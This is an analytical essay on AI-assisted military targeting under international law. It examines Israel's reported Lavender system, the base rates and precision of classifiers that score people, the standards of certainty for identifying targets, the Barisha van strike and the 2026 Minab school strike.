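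The Israel Defense Forces told the *Guardian* that a member of an organised armed group is a lawful target and that its legal policy on this did not change during the war. That can be true even if the officers are right about the widening. A private in Hamas's military wing may have been a lawful target all along, while the army's own orders had kept it from targeting him at home. The army would then have changed something like its rules of engagement, while the legal category stayed the same.

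Lavender reportedly drew on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers gave it information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It found characteristics these people shared, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. Accounts of the system often say its inputs included whether someone was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changed phones every few months or moved house frequently. Those examples come from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The book describes a "target machine" but never mentions Lavender, so the examples are weaker evidence of what the system used than of what a senior officer had in mind.

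The threshold for inclusion varied. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors kept demanding more targets. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

Some of that problem may have started in the training data. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the examples. Even a model that learns perfectly from such examples will mark civil defence workers, because its trainers defined the class too broadly.

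About two weeks into the war, staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Measuring the error rate was a sensible precaution, and the one Wolf puts first. But Hamas also governed Gaza, so people affiliated with it did not necessarily have a fighting role. The result also applies only to the threshold in force when staff drew the sample, so it is a poor guide to Lavender's accuracy on days when officers lowered the threshold.

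The known errors included militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using an operative's former phone. B. said that most of the mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. These mistakes are largely failures of identification, and a better classifier would not have prevented them. Officers reportedly checked only that the person was male, usually within seconds, reasoning that the groups' military wings have no women. The check could therefore reveal that the wrong person had the phone only if that person was female.

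Other programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, then tracked the people on the lists and alerted officers when someone on the lists entered their family home. The army bombed these homes, subject to a preset limit on civilian deaths. One source described adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had dropped. Another said the lists had included some minors.

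The six accounts are not fully consistent, so it is uncertain how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted, even if one accepts that it happened. One officer said it lasted only a week or two, mainly because the army wanted to save munitions. Others said that Lavender's lists received general approval about two weeks into the war and were used most fully some weeks later. By April 2024, sources said, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes.

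### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military denies most of this. In a statement first published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about operatives in Gaza. The IDF says it is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and that staff may not identify someone as a target solely because he is in it. According to the IDF, an analyst must assess the intelligence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander who did not identify the target then decides whether to strike.

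According to the IDF, the analysts' standing procedure uses the legal categories directly, defining targetable people as members of an organised armed group or direct participants in hostilities. The IDF also argues that better access to existing intelligence reduces mistakes. It told the *Washington Post*, in a report republished by the NZ Herald, that its tools had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process".

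This account is coherent and matches how many armed forces use databases. A person could appear in such a system as a lead, and an analyst could then find that he is a civilian. SpaceWar, a news site, questioned the distinction in April 2024. If Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, a database of suspected members is in effect a list of potential targets. Suspected members are still different from confirmed ones, but that difference depends entirely on whether someone checks that each suspect is a member.

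The two sides disagree about whether any system rated people. The IDF told the *Guardian* that it does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, adding that the army had used the system in May 2021 and that people made the final decisions. The lecture may have concerned an earlier or different tool, but it is hard to reconcile with the denial.

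It is harder to tell whether analysts examined each name. The IDF statement describes the procedure, while the six officers describe what they did in the first weeks of a war, and an army under pressure can ignore a strict procedure. Figures on how many of Lavender's names the analysts rejected would help, but the statement gives none.

### Whether resemblance can show membership

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the officers' description is accurate. The central objection to using such a system for target lists is then as follows:

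1. In law, a member of an armed group is a target because of his function, and a civilian becomes one because of what he does.
2. The model measures how closely a person's data resemble those of known members.
3. Resembling a member is neither a function nor an act.
4. A high score therefore does not give a lawful ground for attacking anyone.

The description of the law fits groups like Hamas but not a regular army, whose soldiers are targets because they belong to it. The description of the model would not fit a program that detected people carrying munitions. Civil defence workers can resemble fighters without sharing their function, since both may call many people during an air raid and rush to places that have just been bombed.

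Defenders of these systems can reply that human analysts also infer membership from patterns, since nobody can observe a person's function directly. Vestner compares algorithmic profiling to "signature strikes", in which a force attacks people whose activities fit a behavioural profile without knowing who they are. The US manual's signs of membership are also patterns, and even a uniform is a proxy for membership. Human judgment also has faults that software may lack. B. told +972 Magazine that he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

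The score may also be only one of several sources. *Israel’s Targeting AI*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute, says it is much more likely that the software finds patterns in the data while people create the actual target. If that is right, the objection is to a practice that a well-run headquarters would not allow.

The reply succeeds against the strongest version of the objection. Evidence does not have to be identical to the thing it proves, so a score can count as evidence that a man is a fighter. But the comparison with human analysts is a weaker defence than it seems. Attacking on patterns is not right just because people already do it, and Maddocks's worry about loose signs of membership applies to human analysts too. A human analyst can at least give a reason that a colleague can test, for example that the man was seen moving rockets on Tuesday. Wolf thinks it unlikely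 that an operator could retrace how a complex model reached its result in the time military operations usually allow. An operator might manage a plausibility test, which means checking whether the result looks right.

The claim that a score is only one source is persuasive if the other sources are independent of it. The IDF stresses that its tools produce no intelligence that an analyst could not obtain without them. This eases the concern that the tools invent evidence, but it also means that an analyst who confirms a score by rereading the same phone records has not found a second source, and errors in those records can affect both the score and the check. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

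A score therefore seems acceptable as a reason to investigate someone, but not as the stated reason for putting him on a target list. An analyst who proposes adding a man to the list should be able to write down what the man does for the group and how this is known, without relying on the score.

The same test applies to buildings. The IDF describes the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) as a tool that directs analysts to objects with a greater potential for "military affiliation". A house where a fighter's parents live has a link to him, but that doesn't mean it contributes to military action. The house should not go on the list as a target in its own right unless the analyst can name a military use, such as a weapons store in the basement.

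## How certain an identification must be

An analyst may have a description of what a man does for an armed group, but somebody still has to be sure enough that the description is true and that the man on camera is the same man. US forces call the required degree of certainty positive identification. Most of the standing US rules of engagement are secret, but troops often carry an unclassified card summarizing the rules for a particular mission. The card for the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined positive identification as reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target.

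Positive identification covers both classifying a target and finding the right one, so a facial recognition match is not enough if the man is not a lawful target. A record that was correct last year is not enough either, because positive identification concerns the present.

When several people share the work of targeting, it can become unclear who is responsible for confirming the target's identity. When the US military revised its instruction on forecasting collateral damage, *Damage Estimate Methodology*, it reworded the first of five basic questions because positive identification is not primarily the damage analyst's job. The analyst has to trust that someone else has done it. Software can add to the confusion, because an officer may assume that the program has identified the target while its developers assume that the officer will.

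### Reasonable certainty, near certainty and the benefit of the doubt

Reasonable certainty is the usual American standard. The *USAF Intel Targeting Guide*, an older Air Force manual, links it to having several sources of information that together let an analyst decide with that degree of certainty.

President Obama's 2013 guidance on counter-terrorism strikes outside active war zones set a stricter standard. It required near certainty that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. US strikes in part of Somalia had to meet a near-certainty standard until President Trump designated the area one of "active hostilities" in 2017, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The standard was a policy, so a president could drop it without a change in the law.

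The presumption of civilian status instead tells an attacker what to assume when the evidence is unclear. The Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* rejected any legal duty to presume civilian status from its first edition in 2015 until July 2023. The old text said that a presumption would demand more certainty than the realities of war allow and might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts compare the old and new wording with other countries' rules.

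| Text | What an attacker must do when status is unclear |
|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, on people | In case of doubt, consider the person a civilian |
| Additional Protocol I, on objects | In case of doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is in military use, presume that it is not |
| United Kingdom's position on the protocol | Apply the presumption only where the doubt is substantial |
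| Harvard manual on air and missile warfare | Attack a normally civilian object only on reasonable grounds to believe that it has become, and remains, a military objective |
| US manual, 2015 to July 2023 | Presume nothing, but do not attack on merely hypothetical or speculative grounds |
| US manual, July 2023 revision | Presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives |

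The July 2023 US presumption covers objects of every kind, while the protocol's covers only those normally dedicated to civilian purposes. If software marks a bridge as a military supply route, for example, the protocol's presumption does not apply, because a bridge is not normally dedicated to civilian purposes. The US presumption also applies before any doubt has arisen, whereas the protocol's applies only when the evidence is mixed. Nasu and Watts think this goes too far and would have preferred something like the "reasonable grounds" formula.

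Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, objects in another post in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series that the manual never explains how much information overcomes the presumption. He quotes the law professor Geoffrey Corn, who argues that commanders are "entitled to some indication of what is sufficient". In Cox's experience there is almost always some doubt, so a rule that starts from doubt without saying how to resolve it is hard to advise on.

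The gap matters more once software is involved, because a flag on a screen is information that indicates something, so on a loose reading of the manual any flag could overcome the presumption. Nasu and Watts also ask whether a higher headquarters could rebut the presumption on behalf of individual soldiers. If it could, it might try to do so for thousands of people at once by announcing that everyone above a certain score counts as a fighter. The manual's reference to a decision-maker's "good faith exercise of military judgment" suggests that such an announcement would not be enough, but the manual doesn't explicitly rule it out.

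### Whether the standard should be a number

None of these standards is a percentage, partly because the evidence can seldom be added up. An analyst may have a drone video, a neighbour's report and half of a phone call, with no sound way to combine them into one figure. Another reason is that the certainty an attacker needs seems to depend on the circumstances. Nasu and Watts cite Norway's military manual, under which attackers weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking, and the lawyer William Boothby, who thinks an object's dubious character may justify attacking it if the alternative is to suffer a surprise attack. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the requirement as a single threshold, at which an attacker is "certain enough".

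There is still a decent case for setting a numerical threshold. Without one, two officers can both claim reasonable certainty when one means 60 per cent and the other 95, and no inspector could show that either was wrong. Software that scores people needs a cut-off, and if the rules don't set one, an engineer or a duty officer will. A numerical threshold would also address Cox's complaint.

The best objection to a numerical standard is that nobody could tell whether a force was meeting it. That would require knowing the true identity of a large sample of targets, and after a strike the attacker often doesn't find out. People under time pressure may also stop looking for contrary evidence once the screen shows the required figure. A more common objection is that setting a number authorises mistakes in advance. A 95 per cent standard, just met by each of 20,000 attacks, would mean about 1,000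 attacks on the wrong people. This objection is weaker because a standard of "reasonable certainty" also allows some mistakes, without specifying how many.

A numerical threshold therefore makes more sense as a condition for using the software than as the test for a strike. A commander could allow analysts to cite a program's flags only if recent checks in the same area had found at least 95 per cent of a sample to be correct. The officer approving an attack would still have to be reasonably certain about the particular person.

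### What a confidence score measures

Many detection programs attach a score to each result, for example "vehicle, 0.92". For several reasons, this score can differ from the probability that the target is lawful.

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 92 per cent of the detections it scores at 0.92 are correct. Training does not guarantee this. A model can be very good at ranking likely vehicles above unlikely ones and still give scores that are much too high throughout. Engineers can measure and correct the mismatch if they have enough cases in which they know the right answer. Some scores are not meant as probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 100, like the one Lavender reportedly used, a score of 80 may mean only that someone looks more like a militant than a person who scored 79.

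Calibration can also fail when conditions change. A detector tested on daytime video of open desert may be overconfident on a wooded hillside at night. When the targets are people, the war itself can cause the change. A model might treat frequent changes of address as a sign of membership in an armed group. If bombing then drives whole districts from their homes, the scores of many thousands of civilians will rise within a week, although nothing else about their conduct has changed.

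A score such as "vehicle, 0.92" rates the shape in the picture, and a membership score measures resemblance to known members. Neither covers the later steps that Wolf distinguishes, in which the force has to match the listed person to a phone and the phone to a place. If each of three steps is right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are unrelated, all three are right only about 86 per cent of the time, so an officer who sees only the first figure will be too confident.

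Reports about these systems also tend to confuse accuracy with precision. Accuracy is the share of all the model's classifications that are correct, including civilians it correctly leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged people or objects that the model identified correctly. Anyone deciding whether to attack a flagged person or object needs to know the precision. The 90 per cent that officers reported for Lavender was in effect a precision figure, since it came from a sample of people the system had flagged.

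*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of the project's early detections were wrong. Yet during one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A program that is wrong most of the time can still be useful if people use it only to decide where to look.

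### A million people and one classifier

A model's accuracy can be much higher than its precision, the share of people it flags who are fighters. In an invented example, a force screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters. Its model finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The model classifies about 98.7 per cent of people correctly, but only about 74 per cent of those it flags are fighters, and the other 9,700 are not.

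The model flags 27,000 fighters and misses 3,000. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 970,000 people, which is 9,700. The list therefore has 36,700 names on it, and about 26 per cent of them are not fighters. The model's accuracy is nevertheless 98.7 per cent, because it correctly passes over 960,300 people. (A program that flagged nobody at all would be 97 per cent accurate.)

In general, if *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *d* the share of fighters the model finds and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, then

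share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

The table keeps *d* at 90 per cent and varies the other two. Each cell gives the share of flagged people who are not fighters.

| Fighters in the population | 0.1% of others wrongly flagged | 1% wrongly flagged | 5% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 27% | 79% | 95% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 64% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 33% |

The same model, with the same error rates, produces a list that is 9 per cent wrong in one population and 79 per cent wrong in another. A vendor who tests the software on a sample that is half fighters and half civilians will get a precision of about 99 per cent, but that figure is of no use to a force that plans to screen a city. The force also has to guess at *p*, because it does not know in advance who the fighters are.

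Raising the cut-off reduces wrong flags but misses more fighters. If a stricter setting cut wrong flags to 0.1 per cent but found only 60 per cent of the fighters, about 5 per cent of the list would be wrong and it would miss 12,000 fighters, four times as many as before. Since a force may take missed targets into account when it judges what is feasible, the law doesn't simply require the strictest setting.

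Independent evidence reduces mistakes more. If analysts checked each of the 36,700 names against a source with no connection to the model's data, and that source confirmed 90 per cent of the real fighters and 5 per cent of the others, the list would shrink to 24,300 fighters and 485 other people. The share of mistakes would fall from 26 per cent to 2 per cent. Most of that gain would disappear if the second source drew on the same records as the model.

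A flag alone in the original example would fail all three standards on any sensible reading. Few people would call themselves reasonably certain of something that is false about one time in four. The flag falls further short of near certainty, and it provides no information about whether bystanders are in the building. The presumption would also still apply, because a 26 per cent chance that someone is not a fighter is plainly doubt, and it would be odd not to call that doubt substantial. The weak point in this argument is again the US manual's word "indicates", since a flag that raises the chance that a person is a fighter from 3 per cent to 74 per cent could be said to indicate that they are one.

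In the best cell of the table, only 1 per cent of flags are wrong, so the objection to relying on a flag can't rest mainly on the error rate. Such a flag might well be stronger evidence than many informants provide. But a force would still have to confirm the 1 per cent with a recent test under local conditions, check that "fighter" means the same in the training data as it does in law, and establish that the man at the address is the man on the list. A force that had done all this would no longer be relying on the flag alone.

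Criminal law adds little pressure to do it. Cox argues that the law does not need a presumption, because under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires awareness that the target is a civilian. But an officer who approved the whole list in the example would know that roughly 9,700 people on it were not fighters, without knowing which ones. A rule based on knowledge about individual targets is poorly suited to this situation, which is an argument for keeping the presumption. Cox does accept that attacking without overcoming the presumption might count as a lesser violation.

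### Hostile act and hostile intent

Troops may also use force in self-defence against people who do not belong to any class of targets. In that case, they have to identify a threat.

US rules permit this in response to a hostile act or a demonstration of hostile intent. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for US military lawyers, defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property that the rules designate. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force against any of these. Using force to obstruct the forces' mission is also a hostile act, and threatening to do so is also hostile intent. The definitions come from standing rules issued in 2005, which were due for revision when the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) examined them. The handbook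 still treated them as current in 2020.

Troops at any level may judge whether an attack is imminent, based on all the facts known to them at the time, and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". They should try to calm the situation if time allows, but they don't have to. Superiors can restrict the force a unit uses to carry out its mission, but they cannot take away a unit commander's right and duty to defend the unit.

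Software can sometimes detect a hostile act. A radar that tracks a rocket on its way to a base has detected the use of force itself, which needs little interpretation. Hostile intent is much harder to detect, because it concerns what someone is about to do and why. Software can identify a van and track it heading for troops at 15 miles an hour, but a bomber and a man driving home from work may produce exactly the same track.

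A model could look for patterns that tend to precede attacks, such as a vehicle that slows down, turns and comes back. The problem shown in the table would be worse here, because few drivers are attackers. If one approaching vehicle in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 90 per cent of attackers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of other drivers, more than nine in ten of its flags will be wrong. Soldiers may reasonably accept more doubt when their own lives are at stake, but hardly that much. The loose meaning of "imminent" adds to the risk, because someone could treat a forecast as a threat.

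The handbook describes a better way to find out what a driver intends, by giving the driver something to respond to. At a checkpoint, soldiers can use signs, loudspeakers, barriers, lights and finally warning shots, and whether the driver slows down is evidence of intent. The handbook calls this use of graduated force a "threat assessment process". This process takes time and distance, and a detector that spots a vehicle two kilometres away instead of 300 metres could provide both. Software may therefore do more to help soldiers judge intent by giving them time to warn the driver than by predicting what the driver will do.

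### The van at Barisha

On the night of October 26, 2019, US special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha to capture or kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group. During the raid, US aircraft fired on a van a few hundred metres away. Two cousins in the van, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The third man, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of the arm.

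Barakat says the three were farm labourers who had finished work at an olive press, and that his friends were driving him home. The shortest route to his village ran through Barisha. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they did not know about the raid, saw no warning and had no weapons. "We kept moving normally," he said. After the first hit they fled the van, and the aircraft fired at them again.

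General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days later that the van had "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed". In 2020 the Pentagon looked into NPR's reports of civilian deaths and rejected them, maintaining that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots. US Central Command, which oversees forces in the region, later said it had ordered no formal investigation because it found the allegations "not credible".

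*Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes the contents of the 2020 report, a redacted copy of which NPR obtained through a lawsuit. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had fought combatants moments earlier. It turned towards the compound, with soldiers about 344 metres ahead. The troops watched it travel 165 metres without trying to turn it back. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road about 15 metres in front of it. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

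That is far too little time for a failure to stop to be good evidence of a driver's intent. The report also mentions two earlier bursts of fire near the village, meant to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat says the men did not see them. The military's other evidence is thin. A pilot took a second explosion as a sign that the van was carrying weapons, but the report could not establish what had exploded. An official conceded in a 2020 email that nobody had fired from the van. An analyst recommended a short top-secret annex to support the description of the men as "unlawful enemy belligerents", but Central Command found no record that anyone had written it. The investigators apparently never contacted Barakat. None of this proves that he is right, though his lawyers have receipts showing that he took olives to a press in the days before the strike.

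Central Command opened a second review, and in mid-2024 it said the review was nearly finished and would make a "final determination" on whether the men were civilians, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the military has never released the results.

Shabibi's article, published by the monitoring group Airwars with the Intercept, also describes the software's role, which became public only in 2026 through Manson's book. Most US surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. NPR's earlier reporting does not mention AI. Both versions can be true if the software drew attention to the vehicle and troops then watched it themselves, but no public document gives the order of events.

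If this account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and a score of 0.99 for "vehicle" would have been justified. The disputed judgment was that the people inside meant to attack, and the detection was no evidence of that. A more precise detector would have found the same van. Finding it sooner might have made a difference if that had left the driver enough road to obey a warning, but the public accounts don't give the time between Maven's detection and the first shots.

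## Checking that a listed target is still a military one

The van at Barisha was in view for about a minute before the aircraft fired. A building can stay on a target list for decades, so a force has far more time to check it, but someone else may also take over the building in that time.

### What "everything feasible" means

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, which means whatever is practicable given the time, information and equipment available. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains that no fixed set of measures satisfies this duty. Commanders who attack from a distance usually depend on intelligence agencies for information, but they must still judge how reliable it is. A report written for the UN tribunal on the former Yugoslavia after NATO's 1999 bombing campaign said that commanders must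 also set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets.

The tribunal report's point implies that the duty covers record-keeping. The armed forces may have had ten years to keep a target's file accurate, even if the officer using it has only ten minutes and may be able to do little more than read it. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites commentators who argue that the duty extends up the chain of command for this reason. Senior officers can order an agency to update its satellite imagery, which a junior officer has no authority to do.

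The American wording is looser than the protocol's. The Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* tells those who use force to distinguish lawful targets "in good faith based on the information available to them at the time". It treats precautions as a matter of diligence and adds that mistakes are not in themselves a breach. A lawyer applying the protocol would ask whether anyone could have checked the target. The manual still requires feasible precautions, but it gives a force more room to defend its decision by citing the information it already had.

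### Required and optional checks

US forces carry out the duty through several checks, not all of which are compulsory.

| Check | What it establishes | Standing in US practice |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | Whether the record of a site is still accurate | An internal rule calls for it every three to five years |
| Target vetting | Whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate | Optional: the staff do it if the commander asks |
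| Target validation | Whether a strike would be lawful and fit the commander's guidance and the rules of engagement | Required before a target goes on the target list |
| No-strike list | Whether the site is a protected place, such as a school or hospital | A standard check, but only as good as the list |
| Review before the strike | Whether a planned target is still legitimate | Common practice in the last 24 to 48 hours |

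A former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the main US target database, described the three-to-five-year rule in a Sky documentary. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites that account. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the final review, based on interviews with former military officials.

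Vetting, which checks whether a target's file is accurate, is optional, while validation is required. Validation is mostly a legal and operational judgment, and a lawyer can apply the law correctly to false facts. If the file wrongly describes a site as a naval facility, the lawyer may find the strike lawful because a naval facility is a lawful target. According to *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from Just Security, US doctrine partly closes this gap because it also expects targeting officers to use current data from all sources instead of accepting a database label. A commander who skips vetting still legally has to verify the target in some other way.

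A no-strike list protects only the places entered on it, and a school missing from it looks like any other building. The list also cannot correct the target list if staff compile both from the same old pictures. A former Pentagon official told TribLive that the no-strike list was known to be out of date while he worked there, and that updates stopped after the Trump administration cut the responsible staff. US Central Command disputed reports that it had only one person on the mission, but gave no details.

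### How a school stayed in the records as a naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school was in Minab, a city in southern Iran. It shared a block with a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The base was a lawful target, and the school building had once been part of it.

Between 2013 and 2016 the building became a separate site. Watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. According to Kumar, satellite images examined by Human Rights Watch show that the dividing wall went up between February and September 2016. The school also had a website with photographs of girls in uniform.

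*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes an image from December 1, 2025, three months before the strike, that shows people in front of the school and new gates, walls and probable guard positions in the naval base. An analyst studying the IRGC's activity there would therefore have had good reason to look at recent pictures of the block.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, says that at least one analyst noticed the school and flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. That tool had no link to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official database US forces use to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

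The MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The DIA is replacing it with a more automated system, MARS, but the transition is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

Old technology is only part of the explanation. According to Harici, a Turkish news site, both the MIDB and MARS indicated that information needed updating before use, and staff had given fixed facilities a low priority. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The sources believed that bypassing the warnings contributed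 directly to the strike.

The former DIA analyst's account may help to explain why. He said that the database held hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, that analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of them, and that managers accepted the slow pace of updating. If most records were overdue, most would presumably have carried a warning. Warnings on almost every record give an officer little help in deciding what to check first, though that is a poor reason to check nothing.

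### The strike and the death toll

A Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and between 170 and 264 pupils were there. Just Security puts the strike between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m. Amnesty International's satellite evidence suggests that the school was still standing at 10:23, which would narrow the period to about twenty minutes.

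According to Just Security, three missiles struck in quick succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and called parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. AP's more cautious reconstruction (2026) attributes at least one missile to the United States. Kumar notes that imagery also shows at least seven impacts inside the naval compound, including one on the roof of a medical clinic.

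Published death tolls range from about 156 to 182. Woodcock and Dorsey give at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff, and at least 95 wounded. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) has the highest figure, citing Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 adults died. But AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* says state media reported 168 deaths in total, most of them children, so some of the disagreement may come from outlets interpreting the same number differently. The UN experts in the AP story counted at least 178 civilian deaths in two strikes, 22 of them in another city, which leaves 156 in Minab. Recording each victim by name and age is the best way to settle the question, and Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes the group's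 attempt to do this.

### An inquiry that nobody has published

President Trump told reporters on March 7 that the strike was "done by Iran", ProPublica reported. By then, the first two stages of the US military's damage assessment, completed within a week of the strike, had indicated that US forces hit the school, according to CNN.

By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace it, but another source said both could have gone ahead at the same time. The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Central Command reportedly let only a few officers see the results. Commanders who were still bombing Iran may therefore have missed information that could have prevented a similar mistake.

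The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. On May 19 its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the Pentagon was "coming to an end" of the investigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The official who spoke to CNN said the further delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The findings were still unpublished in late October.

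### What part AI played

The first reports attributed the strike to human error. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary inquiry had traced it to outdated DIA data. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, Albergotti reported that the people who compile target lists and read satellite images were at fault. His sources said that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years.

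Bloomberg's September report, which cited officials familiar with the unpublished inquiry, had a different emphasis. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the report, according to which investigators identified a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, an incorrect classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

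These accounts conflict only if the early sources meant that software had no role at all, which some of them came close to saying. Otherwise, they are compatible. People introduced the error in the record, or failed to correct it, long before Maven was in wide use, and Maven may then have contributed to a strike based on that record.

On that point the later account deserves more weight, because its sources knew the inquiry's findings, while the earlier sources spoke within three weeks of the strike. But all the sources are anonymous, and "recommended" could mean several things. Maven may have proposed a site that nobody was considering, moved an existing target up a list, or matched a target that planners had already chosen to a weapon. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, which is compatible with all three.

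Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school. The argument is good on what software can do but weaker on how the military used it. Automated comparison of old and new images was the tool best able to find the new wall, but in the process he describes, reviewers send a target for comparison only after they notice an anomaly. A reviewer who had only the outdated file would have had little reason to suspect one.

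### Whether the strike broke the law

A functioning school is a civilian object, and nobody has produced evidence of military use on the day of the attack. Lawyers disagree about whether hitting it by mistake breaches the principle of distinction. Under the objective reading in Just Security, the target must actually be a military objective, so a sincere but negligent belief may reduce an officer's blame but does not make the attack lawful. The United States accepts an attack based on a reasonable, good-faith belief. Under the US position, lawfulness therefore depends on what the attackers did to check their belief, which the duty of precaution also covers.

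The case that US forces breached that duty is strong. The site was fixed and visible by satellite, and it had looked like a school for about ten years. Law professor Marko Milanovic, cited in Völkerrechtsblog, finds it hard to believe that the military could not have identified the school when journalists did so from public sources. Human Rights Watch also concluded in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

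The force needed to re-check only the targets it was about to strike, which weakens the best defence, that no agency could keep hundreds of thousands of records current. The Decoder cites reports that Maven and Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If comparing a recent image of each with its file took half an hour, the work would take 500 hours, or just over three working days for twenty analysts. Even five times that would be little work compared with the preparations for a war. Hurry is also a weak excuse for failing to check a target struck on the first day, because the attackers chose when to begin.

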